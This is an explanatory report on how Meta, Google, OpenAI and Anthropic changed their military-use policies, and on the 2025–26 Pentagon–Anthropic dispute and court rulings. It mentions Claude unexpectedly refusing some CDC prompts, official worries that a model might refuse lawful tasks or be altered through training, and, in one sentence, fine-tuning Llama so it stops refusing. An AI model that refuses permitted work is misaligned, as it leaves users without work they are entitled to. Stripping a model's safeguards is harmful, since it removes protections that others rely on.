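Meta's Llama models are open-weight, which means the company publishes the trained model's files and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Users must accept a licence and an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to the main US export controls on military goods. Like OpenAI's old ban, this prohibition is listed as an example under a broader heading, in this case activities that risk death or bodily harm.

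On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to China's army had used Llama anyway. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the army's Academy of Military Science, had further trained a version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was, and a Meta research executive dismissed the quantity of data as "a drop in the ocean". Two other researchers, at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

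Meta responded that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But it had no practical way to stop the researchers, who already had the files.

The following Monday, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft faster. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was adapting it for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The Reuters report may have affected the timing of the announcement, but Meta had probably begun arranging the partnerships before the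 report appeared.

Clegg did not mention that Meta's policy prohibited military use, but news outlets did. NDTV described the decision as an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Clegg's main argument was about competition. China and other rivals were developing open models, he wrote, and America and its allies would be better off if the world adopted American ones. He listed no military use that Meta would refuse to support, and wrote that the countries using AI were responsible for using it ethically and in line with international law.

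### Why a policy on downloadable models is hard to enforce

Monitoring, classifiers and account bans require the developer to have access to the model while people use it, and Meta loses that access once someone downloads Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see users' inputs to a downloaded model or its outputs unless users choose to share them. Meta cannot withdraw the files either. A user with some technical skill can train the model further so that it stops refusing certain requests.

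These same features make Llama attractive to armed forces. Joel Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, pointed out in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that governments can run Llama without sending sensitive data through another AI company, train it on their own classified information and install it on devices in the field. He was promoting the fact that Meta would not monitor how they used it.

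The licence is Meta's only remaining means of enforcement. Meta could sue a user who breaks it, but that threatens an American contractor with lawyers and a reputation to protect far more than a Chinese army laboratory, which has little to fear from a lawsuit. The ban therefore mainly restrained people who were inclined to obey it. Lifting it for American users made a large legal difference to a company like Lockheed Martin but none to the researchers behind ChatBIT.

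This also partly justifies Meta's decision. Keeping the ban for everyone would have denied Llama to the US military while the Chinese military experimented with it. But Meta had made that experimentation possible by releasing the model's files, and an exception for allies does nothing to stop it.

Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not mention any exception for governments. It repeats the ban on military use and espionage and adds references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. An agency or contractor whose project breaks the rules can email Meta, which considers requests "on a case-by-case basis" but gives no criteria in its FAQ.

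In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government". The Llama 4 policy, read alone, appeared to bar all of these armies from using the model.

### What each company left in public view

| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Meta, November 2024 |
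|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule afterwards | No ban on military use; bans on harm and weapons | Bans still in place, with a notice that government contracts may differ | Ban on military use still in place, with no exception in the text |
| Who gained permission | Every customer | Selected agencies, without names | US agencies and contractors, then a growing list of allies |
| What the company disclosed | A clearer page at first, national security work later | The permitted purpose and several remaining limits | Partners and examples of their work |
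| What stayed hidden | How OpenAI judged indirect harm | The agencies and the contract terms | The terms of the exception and any limits in it |

Deleting the ban kept OpenAI's public text fairly close to its practice. Anyone who compared the old and new pages could see that military work was no longer forbidden as such, and the same rule applied to all customers. But the change also allowed use by armies and contractors that OpenAI had no particular reason to trust, and the policy placed no separate restriction on them until the approval requirement of 2025.

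Anthropic's approach kept that barrier. A police force, a foreign army or a private contractor without an exception still faced the full set of bans, and Anthropic could cite the policy when it turned them away. But the most consequential uses moved into contracts the public could not read. Meta's approach had the same drawback, and its policy also became misleading because it had no equivalent of Anthropic's notice about government contracts.

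Outsiders would have struggled to check any of these rules, however well they were worded. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, drew on a survey of ten leading developers. All ten published lists of permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The centre's later *Meta Transparency Report*, which assessed Meta's disclosures about Llama 4, gave the company no credit for disclosing its largest government contracts or its handling of misuse.

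The companies' announcements suggest that at the end of 2024 Meta was at least as willing as OpenAI to work with armed forces. Meta's partners were adapting Llama for planning operations, a use that went further than the counter-drone work OpenAI had announced and that Anthropic's published exceptions did not cover. Someone comparing only the three policy pages would probably have judged OpenAI the most willing, because only its page had no ban on military or battlefield use.

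## February 2025: Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its AI principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance since 2018. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found the section in an archived copy from 30 January.

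Google's new principles fall under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The principles do not mention weapons, armed forces or surveillance.

| Subject | Deleted section | New principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that breaches international norms | No mention, but a general promise to promote privacy |
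| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" them |
| Overall harm | Google proceeds only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Much the same test |

### A ban compared with a promise to act responsibly

The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep Google's AI in line with user goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human ...". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the mention of human rights an "almost meaningless reference". Due diligence can be demanding, but Google did not explain what its own involves. Listing user goals alongside human rights is also odd, because the two can conflict if the user is an army.

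The old and new texts differ most in what it takes to show a breach. Suppose a leak revealed that Google was writing software to steer missiles. That work would have breached the 2018 text, however carefully Google did it. The same leak would prove little under the 2025 text, because Google could reply that people had overseen the work, lawyers had checked it and the benefits outweighed the risks. An outsider would need Google's internal assessment to argue otherwise.

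Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, over its 2026 agreement on classified military work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) objects to the new approach, arguing that a principle is "something you commit to in advance" so that you cannot reason your way out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case leaves you free to do so.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued, by contrast, that it is unrealistic to fix bright lines years in advance because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He was discussing his earlier attempts to negotiate safety terms for DeepMind with Google. The same worry is reasonable for the 2018 list, parts of which were already hard to apply, but Google could have revised the pledge instead of removing it.

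### The reasons Google gave

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles the same day in Google's post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had since published common frameworks for it. They also described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

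The post did not mention that the list of exclusions was gone. Its section on the principles came after news of an annual report and an updated framework for severe risks. Reporters found the deletion by comparing versions of the page. Bloomberg noticed it first, according to Zeff's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* in TechCrunch. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson answered Bloomberg's request for comment with a link to the post. AFP got the same answer, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

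Google left Sundar Pichai's 2018 post online with the full list, and added a note at the top that it had "made updates to our AI Principles", without indicating what had changed. Anyone who knew to look could compare the two texts. A year later, Google (2026) said the revision reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

Ten days after the change, Axios published *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), in which Hassabis argued that large language models were now widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He wanted Google to help defend against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them.

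His examples do not explain the deletion very well. The 2018 principles expressly allowed cybersecurity work for governments, and nothing in them prohibited defending against a biological attack. Google could have done both without changing the entries on weapons and surveillance.

In April, Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh harms. Both versions include that test, but the 2018 entries on weapons, surveillance and human rights ruled out those uses whatever the benefits. The 2025 version lets Google weigh the benefits of those uses against the harms.

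### The case for the change

A better defence than the one Hassabis gave is that the old text no longer suited the product. The entry on weapons depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", which makes sense for software built to do one job. A general-purpose language model has no single principal purpose. An army could use it to draft letters or to sort targets, and the seller might never know which. A narrow reading of the 2018 ban would hardly have restricted the sale of such a model to a defence ministry, while a broad reading might have blocked the sale because of what one officer could do with it.

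This is a good argument for rewriting the entry, perhaps as a ban on particular uses, but a weaker one for deleting it. Turner later drafted a standard that would have required human control over each use of force while allowing missile defence and logistics. Google did not adopt it, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice. But the draft shows that it is at least possible to write a rule for general-purpose models.

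Google could also point to its competitors, and *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* presented the revision as Google joining them. Amazon and Microsoft, its main rivals in cloud computing, had made no comparable pledge, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some national security work during 2024. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Google loses money by refusing and may prevent very little harm. However, OpenAI and Anthropic still restricted weapons work in their public customer policies, even if they could make exceptions, while Google's principles contained no such restriction after 4 February.

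The change was also narrower than some coverage suggested. Axios said the deleted section "prohibited military use", but Google had never promised to prohibit all military use. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, thought the 2018 pledges had always seemed unlikely to last. Deleting them was at least more honest than leaving them up if Google no longer meant to keep them.

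### The lead-up, and who decided

Google had been moving towards military customers for years. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that the laboratory's technology would never be used for military or weapons purposes, according to Perrigo. By 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to armed forces including those of the United States and Israel. Google and Amazon also supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI tools under a joint contract called Project Nimbus, which staff had protested.

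Turner writes that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But none of this reporting identifies a contract that Google could sign only after removing the pledge. An employee quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says DeepMind's leaders repeatedly told staff that the Israeli work was administrative. If it was, the old principles probably allowed it.

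Some people suspected political pressure because Google published the new principles about two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, said in an April 2025 interview quoted by Turner that he was "very disappointed". He speculated that Google feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information.

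It is unclear who proposed the change and who approved it. Hassabis and Manyika signed the post, and Turner holds Hassabis responsible for removing the prohibitions, but Turner bases this on the post rather than on an account of the decision. The Bloomberg, Washington Post and AFP reports do not identify the decision-makers or establish whether the staff who reviewed projects against the 2018 principles saw the new text before publication.

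Hassabis told Axios that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think through difficult trade-offs in future projects. Some evidence supports him. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". So its reviewers could still stop a weapons project without a published ban, but the public learned of it only because Bloomberg saw the records. Turner adds that reviewers can weigh a use only if they know about it, and they may not know when a customer buys a model for any lawful purpose.

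### Criticism from outside and inside Google

Human rights groups objected within days. In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Amnesty International warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and for software that generates targets, and urged it to restore the old commitments. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". These were predictions; the deletion allowed such work under Google's own rules but did not show that any had begun.

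Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) said it was unclear how closely Google had followed its 2018 principles, but that the company's workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project. Human Rights Watch also took the ease of the reversal as evidence that voluntary rules cannot replace law. Existing law leaves a gap because the European Union's AI Act excludes military uses, as the NYU centre pointed out. The centre accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked it to justify the change and detail the safeguards that would replace the ban.

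Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, made similar requests in a letter to Pichai, published by Senator Markey's office (2025) on 19 February. They asked him to answer seven questions by 7 March, including why Google had dropped the limits and whether it was already developing anything that could be considered a weapon. They also asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before building AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

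Google's staff reacted much more quietly than they had to Project Maven. Some posted jokes on an internal message board, including one that showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?", according to a Business Insider story republished by Kastle FM. In April 2025 about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join a union, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AFP's *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise, challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). They objected to sales to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government. In May 2026, 98% of the union's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition. By then the demands included restoring the deleted pledge and creating an independent ethics body.

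Employees may have disagreed with the change even though their response was muted. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said Google later made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining position.

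### Google's rules for customers did not change

The pledge had applied only to Google itself, and the company did not change its customer policies in February 2025. It had last revised its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (Google, 2024) on 17 December 2024. Google's list of versions (2025) shows no revision to the cloud policy issued on 6 February 2023 (Google, 2023) until July 2025.

The pledge on weapons had not been in Google's generative AI policy. That policy doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, though it bans facilitating violence and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Taken literally, the rule on tracking would prohibit much of what an intelligence agency does. The cloud policy lists violence that can cause death or injury as an example of "illegal activity", so it arguably doesn't prohibit a lawful air strike. Google's current cloud page has a clause against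 assisting the unlawful use of weapons, but that clause appears to apply only to the company's mapping services.

Deleting the pledge therefore gave existing customers no new permissions under these policies, but it removed a published reason for Google itself to turn down a weapons contract.

Google had, however, loosened its generative AI policy seven weeks earlier. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google wrote that the December rewrite "does not introduce any new policies" and that it added exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. The new policy also lets Google make an exception "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", which the announcement did not mention. The only exception stated in Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) was for sexual content with a scientific, educational, documentary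 or artistic purpose.

A defence ministry could easily describe national security as a public benefit and so seek Google's public-benefit exception, though there is no sign that Google wrote the exception for armies. The policy does not specify who at Google would judge such a claim or whether the company would disclose an exception it granted.

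## July 2025 to November 2026: the Pentagon asks for all lawful uses and Anthropic refuses

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each voluntarily loosened their limits on military work. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, demanded that the company accept every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. By March 2026 the two sides were in court.

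### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. The announcement mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems, but did not mention any limits on use.

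Anthropic was already doing more sensitive work than the other three. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the two lawsuits over the dispute, describes the separate usage policy for this work. By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

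This exception was apparently wider than the one Anthropic disclosed in June 2024, when it said it still restricted malicious cyber operations. Anthropic may not regard an American military operation as malicious, but few readers of the 2024 announcement would have guessed that the Pentagon could use Claude for cyber attacks.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two remaining prohibitions. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring recorded. The Pentagon had not treated the prohibitions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

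### Complaints from law enforcement agencies

The first public friction was with civilian agencies. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a September 2025 Semafor report that Anthropic's rules were frustrating the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic banned tracking people without their consent, which is a routine part of many investigations. OpenAI's policy restricted only "unauthorized monitoring", so an agency with a legal basis for monitoring could argue that it was authorised.

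An administration official complained to Semafor that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work. At the time, Anthropic was offering Claude to the federal government for $1, but its rules excluded some of the work the agencies wanted Claude to do.

### The demand for all lawful uses

That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove all its usage restrictions and accept an all-lawful-purposes clause covering the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions. From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and exchanged drafts of the contract.

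On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand a general policy. His AI strategy, which included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly have given Anthropic special terms without an exception from Hegseth.

The Pentagon also had a practical objection. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that there was a considerable grey area around both prohibitions, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. In 2025, Claude did unexpectedly refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and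 Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic may have made the worry worse by trying to be flexible. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Still, a commander would understandably not want to phone a supplier during an attack.

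The Pentagon says it offered compromises. The California ruling confirms that the two sides exchanged drafts but does not give their terms, so it is hard to judge how much the Pentagon conceded. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon would sign only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed the safeguards in both disputed areas. A compromise that only restated existing law would not have met his objections. He thought the law allowed too much surveillance, and a promise to obey it would not make Claude more reliable in a weapon.

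*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company".

### The Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, and implied disapproval because people had been shot.

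Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. However, it later gave the courts news reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals ruling by Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

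Whatever the executive asked, Anthropic apparently did nothing to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and the government did not dispute this in court. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use. But he also wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working, and that concern became part of the case for excluding the company.

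### The ultimatum and the two refusals

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential.

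Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's request on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

| | Mass domestic surveillance | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic refused | Bulk surveillance of Americans | Weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop |
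| Its main reason | Such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and the law has not caught up with AI | Current models are not reliable enough, and proper guardrails do not exist |
| Related work it supported | Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine |

Amodei's example of surveillance shows why a promise to follow the law did not satisfy him. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people. An all-lawful-purposes clause would allow this as long as each step was legal. In his emails to Michael, Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

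His objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, an offer he said it had not accepted. Better models and controls could therefore end the disagreement over autonomous weapons. But better models would make the surveillance problem worse, since they can assemble a more complete picture.

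The refusals covered only a small part of military work. Amodei said the armed forces already used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The next day, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from the two exceptions. It was offering the Pentagon permission for almost everything, even though its public policy barred customers from designing weapons. Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military therefore looks exaggerated, though the company did want to rule out two kinds of operation in advance.

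### The president's order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

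A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic replied that the law allowed Hegseth to restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contract work, and promised to sue. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban.

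Agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday.

The Pentagon prepared its formal case after Hegseth's announcement. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum and described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

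A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that define the risk differently. Congress assigned challenges under one law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
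|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling: unlawful retaliation

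On 26 March, the California court blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that all three violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern. The first threat of a designation came after the dispute reached the press, and the president and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that its "increasingly hostile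 manner through the press" added to the risk.

The Pentagon's technical case also changed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested every new version before deployment. The government offered no contrary evidence and instead argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

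Lin thought the government's other conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael was still trying to agree a contract, and in April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency reportedly began to use. The Pentagon also pointed to a leaked internal memo in which Amodei criticised the department and OpenAI, but the article reporting it appeared the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

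She also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. He did not discuss any in his letters, although the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop using Claude.

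Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts such as hacking, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, also filed a brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but a much weaker justification for an order to the Treasury or a boycott by every defence contractor.

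### The appeals ruling: influence over a model as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

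At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On this view, the two existing prohibitions mattered less than what Anthropic might refuse next. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas said that, even leaving aside the argument about a remote kill switch, the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

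Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny, the ruling means that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 Act if it might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and so "deny" the customer the use of it. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

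The majority reasoned that although Anthropic could no longer reach a model the Pentagon already had, it could manipulate new versions of Claude through training, which shapes what the model will and won't do. The Pentagon could keep an old version, but AI improves so quickly that it would soon be useless. The department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the court wrote. The Pentagon would have to keep accepting new versions from a company that had declared some lawful uses off limits, and any of those versions might refuse a task that the previous one performed.

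The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as free speech, but found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. It found any failure to warn Anthropic beforehand harmless, because the company had since received the evidence and replied to it without changing Hegseth's mind.

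The argument about training is plausible, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google. Refusal training gives a developer influence over what its customers can do, and testing may not reveal every change in a model's behaviour, but all developers train their models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Anthropic differed because it had announced which uses it would refuse. The majority could reasonably treat that as evidence of how the company might use its influence, but a supplier that quietly trained its model to refuse the same tasks would be more dangerous and harder to detect.

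Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Anthropic's conduct did not qualify because it was "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

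The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower than the 2018 Act. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no link between them.

### The request for a rehearing

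On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, and disputes the finding of no retaliation.

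Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of the ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and Catholic theologians have also urged the court to rehear the case (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

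On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the designation under the 2018 Act was still in force.

### The cost of refusing

Anthropic had accepted the usual risk of losing the contract when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Losing an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years would have been unpleasant but probably manageable for a business of Anthropic's size.

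Anthropic estimated that the designation and the government's other measures, if they all stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

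The estimate of lost revenue is Anthropic's own and assumes that the boycott and the president's order took full effect, which courts prevented after less than a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin replied that growth under the court's protection was little evidence of what would happen without it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has since restored some of the pressure on Anthropic. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

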